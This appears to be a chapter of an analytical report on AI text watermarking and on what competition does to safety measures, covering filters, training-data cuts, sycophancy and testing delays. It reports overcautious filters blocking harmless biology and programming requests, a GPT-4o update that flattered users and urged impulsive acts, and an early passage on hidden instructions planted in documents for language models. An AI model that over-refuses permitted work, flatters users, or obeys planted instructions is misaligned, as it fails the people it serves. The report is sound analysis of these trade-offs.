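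Liu and colleagues also mention letting users decide whether their text is marked. An author could turn the watermark on to show a journal which passages came from AI, and leave it off for private letters. Users would have little reason to switch providers, and the company would pay little beyond the cost of offering the option. Teachers and deceived clients would lose nearly all their protection, because the people they want to catch would leave the mark off. In the EU, a provider couldn't normally rely on this design alone, since Article 50(2) requires the mark whether or not the user wants it.

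Liu and colleagues' main example is in-context watermarking, which lets a trusted person add the mark. A teacher hides an instruction in an assignment sheet, perhaps in white text, telling any language model that processes it to favour certain words. If a student uploads the sheet to a chatbot and hands in the answer, the teacher can check it for the resulting word pattern without the provider's key. Other users get unmarked text, and the provider only has to let its model follow the instruction.

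The teacher does most of the work and gets most of the benefit. A student can defeat the hidden instruction by typing the question in their own words, or by pasting the sheet into a plain text editor and deleting the instruction. The method also protects only the class or conference that uses it, so it would do nothing about fake reviews. Attackers hide instructions in documents too, so providers have good reason to train their models to ignore them. A provider that wanted to support teachers would need some way to distinguish their instructions from those of attackers.

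### Counting AI text without exposing writers

*From Forensics to Ecosystems*, by Daniel Susser, John Thickstun and Gili Vidan, proposes a different use for watermarks. A website for scientific preprints could use them to measure how much AI text its submissions contain without judging individual papers, much as epidemiologists test wastewater to follow a disease through a town without testing each resident. A signal too weak to prove that one author used AI can still be useful across thousands of texts. The measurement would normally be too low because it would miss heavily edited text and text from models that don't add watermarks.

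With an ordinary watermark, limiting detection to large batches of papers depends on trust, because anyone who can run the detector on 1,000 papers can also run it on one. In *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, Han and Hashimoto (2026) build this limit into the watermark itself. They argue that precise watermarks are partly self-defeating, because users who fear exposure reword their text and destroy the signal.

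Their method borrows from surveys about sensitive subjects such as illegal drugs. Suppose a random device makes each person give the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27% of the time. If 200 out of 1,000 people have used drugs, about 361 will say yes: 146 who have and 215 who haven't. A researcher who knows the odds can work back to the true share,

(0.361 − 0.269)/(0.731 − 0.269) ≈ 0.20

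while anyone who said yes can plausibly blame the device.

To add the watermark, the software writes a complete response and uses a secret key to label it green or red. It always keeps a green response. It keeps a red one with probability *e*^(−ε), where *e* is about 2.718, and otherwise discards it and writes another. Epsilon (ε) controls how much each text can reveal. At ε = 1, the software keeps 37% of red responses. If half of all possible responses are green, about 73% of the responses users receive will be green, compared with 50% of human texts.

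Suppose a university has 1,000 essays and AI wrote 200 of them. About 546 should be green, 146 from the AI and 400 from students. The university can then estimate that AI wrote about 20% of the essays, give or take 7 percentage points. But a green label raises the chance that AI wrote a particular essay only from 20% to 27%, which is too weak to use as evidence against a student. The estimates in Han and Hashimoto's tests had errors of a similar size, typically about 11 percentage points with only 100 essays at ε = 2, and about 4 in an easier test on web text at ε = 1.

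The provider pays for the computing used on discarded responses. At ε = 1, its software has to write about 1.5 responses for each one it delivers, so generating text takes about 50% more computing. The software also can't show the user each word as it appears, because it may reject the response at the end. Light editing would be a problem too, because with an ordinary hash function, changing one word could switch the label for the whole text.

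Privacy also weakens when one person publishes a lot. About 37 of 50 unedited AI-written blog posts would be green, compared with 25 by chance, a difference of more than three standard deviations. Someone with the key could reasonably suspect the author of using AI.

Researchers, publishers and regulators would benefit from better statistics, and most individual users would face little risk. Teachers and clients would lose the evidence they need in a particular case. The design probably wouldn't satisfy Article 50(2), which requires a system's output to be detectable, because the mark is designed to be hard to detect in single texts.

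### Which objections justify leaving text unmarked?

A company has a good moral reason to withhold a watermark if the mark does serious harm that no limit on detection could prevent. This would be true of a watermark that made medical instructions less accurate, or one that encoded the user's identity in every text, because a stolen key could expose a whistleblower. On current evidence, a well-designed watermark does neither, so Gruber's objection and the fear of tracing are reasons to choose the method carefully and disclose how it works.

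The objections about translation, stigma and false accusation concern what people do after a detector flags a text. A journal's rules can explicitly allow AI translation. A school can require other evidence and hear the student's account before punishing anyone. Providers can make such rules a condition of using the detector, and withdraw access from institutions that punish people on a match alone. Withholding the watermark would be easier to defend if a provider had to give everyone an unreliable detector and could not control its use.

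Some customers want unmarked text so they can deceive people who are entitled to the truth, which is not a good reason to withhold or weaken the watermark. The company may still lose as much revenue when they cancel as it would from any other customer. Better rules may win back a researcher who fears being misjudged, but they won't satisfy a customer who was paying for text that nobody could identify as AI-generated.

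Limits on who can detect a watermark also have to last, because published text keeps its mark. Anthropic already plans to widen access to its detector. A translator who accepts the watermark because only a few organisations can check it may find in five years that everyone can. Providers could reduce this risk by changing keys regularly and destroying the old ones after a fixed period, but they would then be unable to identify older text.

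## When does competition push companies to drop safety measures?

A company may accept that it should mark its text but still fear that customers will leave for a rival that doesn't. How much weight this fear deserves depends on how many customers would leave, what the rival does, and whether marking benefits the company. A simple game with invented numbers shows how these factors interact.

### A game with two companies

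Suppose two companies sell similar chatbots, and each has to decide whether to watermark its text. If neither does, each has 100 units of use. If only one does, it loses 30 units to its rival, leaving it with 70 and the rival with 130. If both do, users can't avoid the watermark by switching between them, but some write their own text or run an open model instead, so each company ends up with 95. These numbers are illustrative.

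| | Rival doesn't mark | Rival marks |
|---|---|---|
| Company doesn't mark | 100 | 130 |
| Company marks | 70 | 95 |

Watermarking its text leaves the company worse off whatever the rival does, by 30 units if the rival doesn't watermark and by 35 if it does. The rival faces the same choice, so neither company watermarks its text.

A penalty of more than 35 units on unmarked output reverses this. With a penalty of 36, a company that marks its output gets 70 if its rival doesn't mark and 95 if it does, while a company that doesn't mark gets 64 or 94. With a penalty between 30 and 35, the stable result is that one company marks and the other pays the penalty. At 33, for example, a company does better by marking if its rival doesn't (70 against 67), but worse if its rival does (95 against 97). If revenue is proportional to use, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be only 3.9 units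 for a company with 130. In a market like this one, regulators would therefore have to rely on their power to order a system off the market.

No penalty is needed to get companies to mark their output if marking loses them fewer users. Suppose each of two companies gets 100 units if neither marks, a company that marks alone loses 1 unit to its rival, and neither loses anything if both mark. Suppose also that marking brings each company that does it a private benefit worth 2 units, perhaps because it can filter its own output out of its training data. A company that marks then gets 101 instead of 100 if its rival doesn't mark, and 102 instead of 101 if its rival does, so both will mark voluntarily.

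More generally, a company will mark its text whatever its rival does if

*F* + *B* > *L* + *C*

where *F* is the penalty for unmarked text, *B* is the private benefit of marking, *L* is the use that a lone marker loses to its rival, and *C* is the use that each company loses when both mark.

The answer depends mostly on *L*, which has to be measured. OpenAI's survey doesn't establish its value, because total use could fall by much less than 30% even if nearly 30% of users used ChatGPT less. If *L* were 6 and *C* were 1, a penalty above 7 would be enough. Anthropic's statement that cancellations had not risen after it announced its watermark suggests that *L* may be smaller still, at least for Claude. The same game can therefore support a strict law or no law at all, depending on *L*, which companies know much better than anyone else.

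### What makes cooperation easier?

Askell and colleagues study a general version of this game. A company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects if it doesn't. Let *a* be its payoff when both companies cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects alone, and *d* when both defect. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

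*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

They identify five factors that make cooperation more attractive. The last two columns apply them to watermarks.

| Factor | Example for watermarks | Change in the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The rival publicly commits to marking | *p* rises |
| Shared upside | People trust AI companies more when all of them mark | *a* rises from 95 |
| Low exposure | Few users leave a company that marks alone | *b* rises from 70 |
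| Low advantage | A regulator fines a company that doesn't mark | *c* falls from 130 |
| Shared downside | A scandal over unmarked text hurts the whole industry | *d* falls from 100 |

With the original numbers, trust doesn't help. A company loses 30 units by marking if its rival is certain not to mark and 35 if its rival is certain to, so trusting its rival to mark gives it slightly less reason to do so itself. Askell and colleagues allow for a similar exception in games where each company does best by doing the opposite of its rival.

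Trust between companies matters when each would rather do what the other does. Suppose the public mainly blames a company that stands out, so that a scandal loses a company 40 units if it alone doesn't mark, but loses each company 20 if neither does. If its rival marks, a company now gets 95 by marking and 90 by not marking. If its rival doesn't mark, it gets 70 by marking and 80 by not marking. It should therefore mark if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. A public promise, such as signing the EU's Transparency Code, could then be enough to change what both companies do.

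The original game also differs from the prisoner's dilemma, the usual model of a safety race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by defecting, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Here both companies are better off without watermarks (100 each) than with them (95 each). Teachers and readers bear the losses, and they aren't players in the game. The companies have no reason to negotiate an agreement unless each values industry-wide watermarking at more than 5 units, whether for profit or because its staff care about the public.

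The remedy depends on who bears the harm. Companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome help in reaching an agreement to keep safety measures. If the harm falls only on outsiders, companies may readily agree to do nothing.

Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They find it most plausible that regulation, liability and customers have made safety failures expensive enough in established industries to keep competition above a minimum standard. AI companies faced much weaker pressure from all three when the paper came out in 2019.

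### Races with one winner

Competition is more dangerous when nearly all the reward goes to whoever finishes first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

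A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *n* teams choose their safety levels without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds *x* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

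*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

with a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. With *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 and five teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity reduces it to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know more. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, these give the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
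|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a team can use it to tell when it needs to take risks. If all capabilities are public and *e* is 1, the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that didn't know how close its rival was would have less reason to cut safety so far.

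Armstrong and colleagues model a race for an AI so powerful that it would settle the competition. Their model describes companies that sell chatbots less well, because the second-best company can still earn billions, a company can correct a mistake in its next version, and a missing watermark doesn't cause a disaster that ruins every company.

Some later models keep the shared disaster but let companies divide their resources or change their speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the firms favour speed more. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares a race between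 three companies with a common rule on how much computing goes to research. The companies get through a dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months in the race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and in 69 months under the rule, with a 4.1% chance. Both race figures are assumptions taken from a published scenario, so the calculation illustrates how much a common rule could matter and doesn't forecast the risk.

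Gan also finds that restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. This supports a company's complaint that it can't make the industry safe alone, but it doesn't show that acting alone achieves nothing.

A large enough shared danger can stop companies from racing, even without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of the research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The paper mainly studies stable outcomes in which firms respond to the current state of the race. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only such outcome. At middling risk, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of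 the other. At high risk, only holding back is stable.

Text watermarks are close to the low-risk case. AI-written essays without watermarks may harm schools, but they don't threaten to destroy both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies' shared interest in survival gives them no reason to protect teachers. Companies may have more reason to cooperate on preventing a catastrophe than on a cheap measure that mostly helps people outside the companies.

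In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can use information only to decide how much risk to take, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can also use it to respond to cheating. AI companies release new models every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic for most safety measures.

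### When unsafe products hurt the buyer

Competition can also make companies invest more in safety. In Tsoy's model, travel agencies all use the same provider's language model and compete partly by having fewer chatbot accidents. After the provider has done its safety training and agreed on its fees, each agency decides how much training to add with its own data.

Suppose five agencies sell fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and *β*, which describes how easily the model learns, is also 0.5. Tsoy's formulas imply that the agencies aim for about 76% more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profits. Part of each agency's benefit from safety training comes from taking business from the others, which adds nothing to the industry's total. But having more agencies in the market also leaves each with less profit to protect, so each aims for less safety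 training.

The provider's work partly replaces the agencies' own. Let *n* be the number of examples the provider uses for safety training. They are less relevant to travel than an agency's own examples, so they count as only *n*^*ρ*, where *ρ* is between 0 and 1. Each agency adds

max(0, *k* − *n*^*ρ*)

where *k* is the level it aims for. Take *k* = 100 and *ρ* = 0.5. If the provider uses 2,500 examples, they count as 50, and each agency adds 50. If the provider uses 3,600, they count as 60, and each agency adds 40. The agencies save money, but their chatbots are no safer. The provider has to go beyond 10,000 examples before its work improves the final product.

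The provider is more likely to go that far when it has many customers, because one improvement to the model benefits all of them and the provider can recover part of that benefit in fees. Tsoy also finds that the provider generally invests more if it charges a subscription than by the token.

Tsoy finds that free open models lower the fees a provider can charge but don't change how much safety training the provider and the agencies choose. This is because an agency's threat to use an open model instead reduces the provider's profit by the same amount however safe the provider's model is. Competition among several providers has the same effect if switching between them is difficult. If switching were easy, price competition would eliminate the providers' profit from serving customers, and they would leave the market.

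Safety can suffer if agencies actually use the open model, because they then do all the additional safety training themselves. The total amount of training is generally lower when no provider does work that benefits everyone. Lower fees could also make a provider's business unprofitable, which would end its safety work.

If a harm falls entirely on outsiders who can't sue or complain effectively, travel agencies using a chatbot won't want any safety training to prevent it, and the provider can't charge them for such training. Competition therefore gives nobody a reason to watermark the chatbot's text, even though it makes the chatbot more reliable.

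### Are rival chatbots close substitutes?

The watermark game assumes that users will readily switch to a rival, but a programmer who finds Claude much better at writing code may put up with its watermark. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) provides evidence on how different the models are, using ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations on LM Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

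Companies keep some distinct strengths. Raman and colleagues compared each company's scores in eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, after adjusting for its overall performance. In 29 of 104 combinations of company and category, the company stayed relatively strong or relatively weak in every quarter. But overall performance has become much more similar. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the best model and the tenth-best shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth-best by 66%. Companies also improved most where they were behind. When a gap was 10 points larger, the next release tended to improve by about 4.8 points more.

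People also spread their use over more companies. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, the effective number of model developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure gives more weight to companies with larger shares, so it rises only if use becomes less concentrated. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, and ordinary chatbot subscribers may be much more loyal.

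The objection that products differ was therefore stronger in 2024 than in 2026. A company with a large lead can more easily keep a safety measure that some users dislike than a company with ten close competitors can. Specialised strengths still help, but only with the customers who need them.

### Switching costs and reputation

Even when a rival's product is just as good, switching takes effort. A user may have saved projects and an annual subscription, and a business may have built its software around one company's model. Suppose two thirds of the 30 units that would have moved in the watermark game stay because switching is too much trouble. A company that marks alone then keeps 90 units while its rival gets 110, and the penalty has to exceed only 15, instead of 35, to make both companies mark.

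However, switching costs can make other safety measures harder to sustain. If customers rarely leave, signing them up first is worth more, so a company has a stronger reason to release a product before finishing its tests. Such a company may therefore find it easy to add a watermark but hard to delay a launch, so we can infer little about one measure from evidence about the other.

Reputation can also protect a careful company, since customers, regulators and rivals remember how it behaved. Askell and colleagues point out that cooperation is generally easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because each can reward or punish the other's past behavior. But repeated dealings don't help with the original numbers. A company's threat to stop watermarking unless its rival also watermarks would give the rival no reason to do so, because the rival prefers 100 units when neither company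 watermarks to 95 when both do.

The threat works if both companies gain from marking together. Suppose marking by both raises trust in AI text enough that each gets 110 instead of 95. A company that secretly stops marking gets 130 until its rival notices and stops too, after which both get 100. If the rival notices after one period, the company that cheated gains 20 once and then loses 10 in every later period. If it values each period at 90% of the one before, those later losses total 90, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If the rival takes five periods to notice, the gains total about 82 and the later losses only about 59, so cheating is worthwhile.

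Text watermarks are invisible, and each company controls its own detector, so a rival might take a long time to notice that a company had dropped its watermark. A detector that rivals or independent auditors could use would shorten the delay.

Customers have difficulty judging whether a safety measure works, which weakens the reward for being responsible. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* points out that a company can announce a watermark without showing that it works. A customer who reads only the announcement can't tell a strong watermark from a weak one. In a small test described in the paper, Google's SynthID-Text was used to mark five passages from an open Google model. The detector found the watermark in four of them, but in none of the ten versions that another model had paraphrased or summarised. Five passages are too few for a reliable detection rate, and a complete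 rewording is a severe test.

Besides marking or not marking, a company can add a weak watermark, which satisfies some of the public and gives users who dislike watermarks less reason to leave. Competition may weaken a safety measure long after every company has officially adopted it.

### Can companies exaggerate the pressure?

When a company blames competition for dropping a safeguard, usually only the company knows how many customers it would have lost by keeping it. It also benefits if people believe the number is high, because it can then save the cost of the safeguard and avoid blame. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, observes that an arms race has become the standard answer when students ask why anyone is still building a technology that might kill everyone. That answer may be partly true, but any company can give it, whatever its actual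 competitive position.

One way to test the excuse is to ask whether the company would support a rule that also binds its rivals. A company that would mark its text if the others did should welcome such a rule. In the original game, a company that cares only about profit would oppose it, because the rule would reduce use of its product from 100 to 95. If a company resists both acting alone and a common rule, it probably objects to the measure itself. It could also have an honest complaint about how a particular rule is written, but then it should be able to name a version it would accept.

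Exaggerating competitive pressure can also create it, as Askell and colleagues feared. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played a race, choosing between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. But each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

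The data did not support the researchers' predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 players and found that people were substantially more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was weaker and reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest analyses. Because the researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, another experiment should test them.

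The players were also not executives and had no customers, regulators or colleagues to answer to. But if companies respond to each other in a similar way, a false belief that a rival has dropped its safeguards could have the same effect as a true one. A company that publicly insists that no one can be careful and still compete gives its competitors a reason to believe it.

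## What do other safety measures cost in users, money and capability?

A text watermark costs little to run, and its main commercial risk is that some customers dislike its purpose. Other safety measures can block a customer's request, make a model less capable, or keep it off the market for months. Companies have published figures for some of these effects, and others are known from customers' complaints.

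### Filters that block dangerous requests

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI models trained to recognise forbidden content, to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which starts from a written list of rules about what Claude may and may not help with. The rules let Claude explain high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model uses the rules to write examples of harmless and harmful conversations, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on them. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as Claude writes it, estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops it if that probability passes a threshold.

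A stricter threshold blocks more dangerous answers but also more harmless ones. An early prototype, which put robustness first, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a commercial product. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the rate of wrongful refusals depends heavily on how much a filter has to cover. The chemical-weapons version also added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users, so Anthropic would have had to spend nearly $124 for every $100 it had spent on running the model.

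Anthropic then made the filters much cheaper. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage system. The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers Claude already produces internally while it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to computing costs.

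In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the two figures come from different models and samples. In their own comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.073% for the older type of system, so the improvement is about a third. The reduction in computing is much clearer, since the new system needed only 3.5% as much as the old one.

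These averages are a poor guide for a customer whose work resembles what the filter is designed to catch. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger biology and hacking skills and much broader filters. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to an older, less capable Claude model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The Decoder reported at launch that the filters left more than 95% of sessions unaffected. But according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had deliberately launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked".

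Independent testers saw the same contrast. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 both with the older model's answers included and with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the model's score on Vals AI's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. Evaluators who ran another test, made up of long practical tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them.

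According to it-daily, some programmers also triggered the cybersecurity filter with harmless projects in C, C++ and Rust because the projects contained words such as "hook" or "unsafe". Rust uses "unsafe" as an ordinary keyword, so a programmer can't simply avoid it.

A company that looks only at its average refusal rate may therefore underestimate how many customers it will lose. Suppose 2% of customers are biologists, every customer sends the same number of requests, and the filter blocks 90% of the biologists' requests and nobody else's. The average refusal rate is 1.8%, but the product is nearly useless to the biologists.

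Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology rules with expert advice, then retrained the classifier. In its tests, the August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or lab results should notice a large improvement. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". It offers verified life scientists access to some Claude models with looser biology filters, but they have to apply.

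Fable 5 also had a hidden filter that restricted help with developing advanced language models. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that users can probe a visible filter for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust, which takes time. A hidden filter could be narrower, it said, letting the company release the model sooner with very few false positives. The filter affected very few customers, but they objected because they couldn't tell when it was affecting them, and Anthropic made it visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), while warning that users might see more false positives as the company refined its filters.

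### Removing dangerous material from training

A filter protects a model only while the developer controls the computers it runs on. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, publishes its Kimi models' weights, the files that let anyone run and modify the models. It can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, or make them use a filter. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, Moonshot instead tried to make the model itself worse at hacking.

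Moonshot had noticed that its models became better at exploiting software flaws with more training, although nobody had set out to teach them to hack. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the skill to security-related text in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

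It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In each test, the model received a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had to take control of the program within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
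| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and the released model was still very capable at hacking. The cuts also moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). Because the aim is relative to other models, it allows Moonshot to release a more dangerous model whenever its competitors have already done so.

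The commercial cost of the cuts was probably small. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The model stayed competitive, though it might have scored higher without the cuts. The cuts may also make the model less useful to people who defend software. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find flaws in old programs that rarely get a security review, and a model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at finding them.

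A filter is easier to correct than a gap in training. Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's biology filter in August without building a new model, but a security team that needs the skills Moonshot removed would have to train them back in. An attacker with enough expertise could try to do the same.

No law required Moonshot to make these cuts, but it did face some government pressure. British and American officials had already tested the previous model's hacking skills (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A week before the release, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware. Moonshot must have removed the training data before that proposal, though it may have expected something similar.

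### Making a chatbot less flattering

A chatbot's flattery may harm the users who like it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so if the update gave seriously bad advice to even one user in 10,000, that would be 50,000 people.

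Users' approval ratings probably contributed to the flattery. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their responses on several measures and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

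A company can train a model to flatter users without intending to. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins if only the main score counts. If approval counts for 40% of the total, the honest answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery.

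OpenAI's checks before release also relied on users' approval. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable data and released the update. It began a full rollback on 28 April and later promised to block future releases over such concerns even when user tests look good.

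The episode complicates the idea that companies fix the harms their customers notice. Users can tell immediately whether an answer is pleasant, but they may never find out that it was bad advice. Thumbs-up ratings, which Google also used to test its watermark, are therefore a poor measure of whether a chatbot should have agreed with someone.

Removing a model that people have grown attached to can also lose a company goodwill. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many ChatGPT users protested that the new model felt colder, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. The restored version lacked the April update that had made GPT-4o extremely flattering, so users weren't simply demanding that flattery back. Some missed GPT-4o's warmth, while others had built their work around it or preferred its writing. The protest shows that changing a chatbot's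 personality can upset paying customers, but not how many would leave if the chatbot only became less flattering.

OpenAI reversed the April update within days, even though its trial users had liked it. The update was easy to undo because the previous version was still available and the problem had become obvious to the public. A model that flattered people just enough to keep them coming back would be a harder test, because its ratings would stay high and few people would complain.

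### Testing and delay

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023. Two years later, testers had only days to evaluate its o3 model, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said this was a time for more caution.

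A company may be able to test just as well in fewer days if it automates tests or learns from earlier models. The shorter schedule is less worrying than reports from people involved in the work that testing had become less thorough and that they lacked resources. More time doesn't always help, either. Another month of the same tests might not have revealed the flattery in the GPT-4o update, because none of them was designed to look for it.

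When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it wrote that it had spent the past few months improving the model's safeguards, but that they were still "stricter than would be ideal". Its main options had been to wait for a more precise filter, which it estimated would delay general access by "weeks or months", to give the model only to selected organisations, or to release it to everyone with a filter that blocked too much.

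Anthropic combined filters with restricted access. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes two models with the same capabilities. Fable 5 is widely available with the filters, while Mythos 5 is available without them only through Project Glasswing, a limited-access programme. Anthropic gives up sales of Mythos 5 to everyone outside the programme, but it recovers much of that revenue by selling Fable 5 to customers who rarely trigger the filters.

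A company might prefer a crude filter to a delay because the filter could cost it far less. As a rough example, suppose a new model would bring in an extra $20 million a week, and a better filter would take ten weeks to build. Waiting would cost $200 million. If the company instead releases the model with a filter that blocks 5% of its use, and earns nothing from blocked requests, it loses $10 million over the same ten weeks. The real loss could be smaller, because a weaker model can answer many blocked requests, or larger, because frustrated customers may take the rest of their work elsewhere. Waiting would become the better choice only if the filter cost the company more than 20 times as much as in this example.

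The comparison assumes that the broad filter makes the model as safe as the precise one would. If it doesn't, the company is also accepting extra risk in exchange for speed. The calculation leaves out benefits to other people, such as patients who might gain from faster medical research.

As a precaution, Anthropic required everyone who used Fable 5 to let the company keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps some of its reasoning tests secret so that developers can't train on them, declined to run its verified evaluation on those terms. Such a requirement can also drive away customers with confidential data, even if the filter never blocks their requests.

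### Who pays and who benefits

The table compares these measures with text watermarks.

| Measure | Who bears the cost | Who mainly benefits | Can users see the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Biologists, security programmers and others with harmless requests; the company, for computing | People an attack might harm | Rarely, though they see the refusals |
| Removing training data | People who defend software; the company, if the model becomes less competitive | People and organisations that hackers might attack | Hardly ever |
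| Less flattery | Users who enjoy agreement; the company, if they leave | Users and the people around them | Sometimes, often only later |
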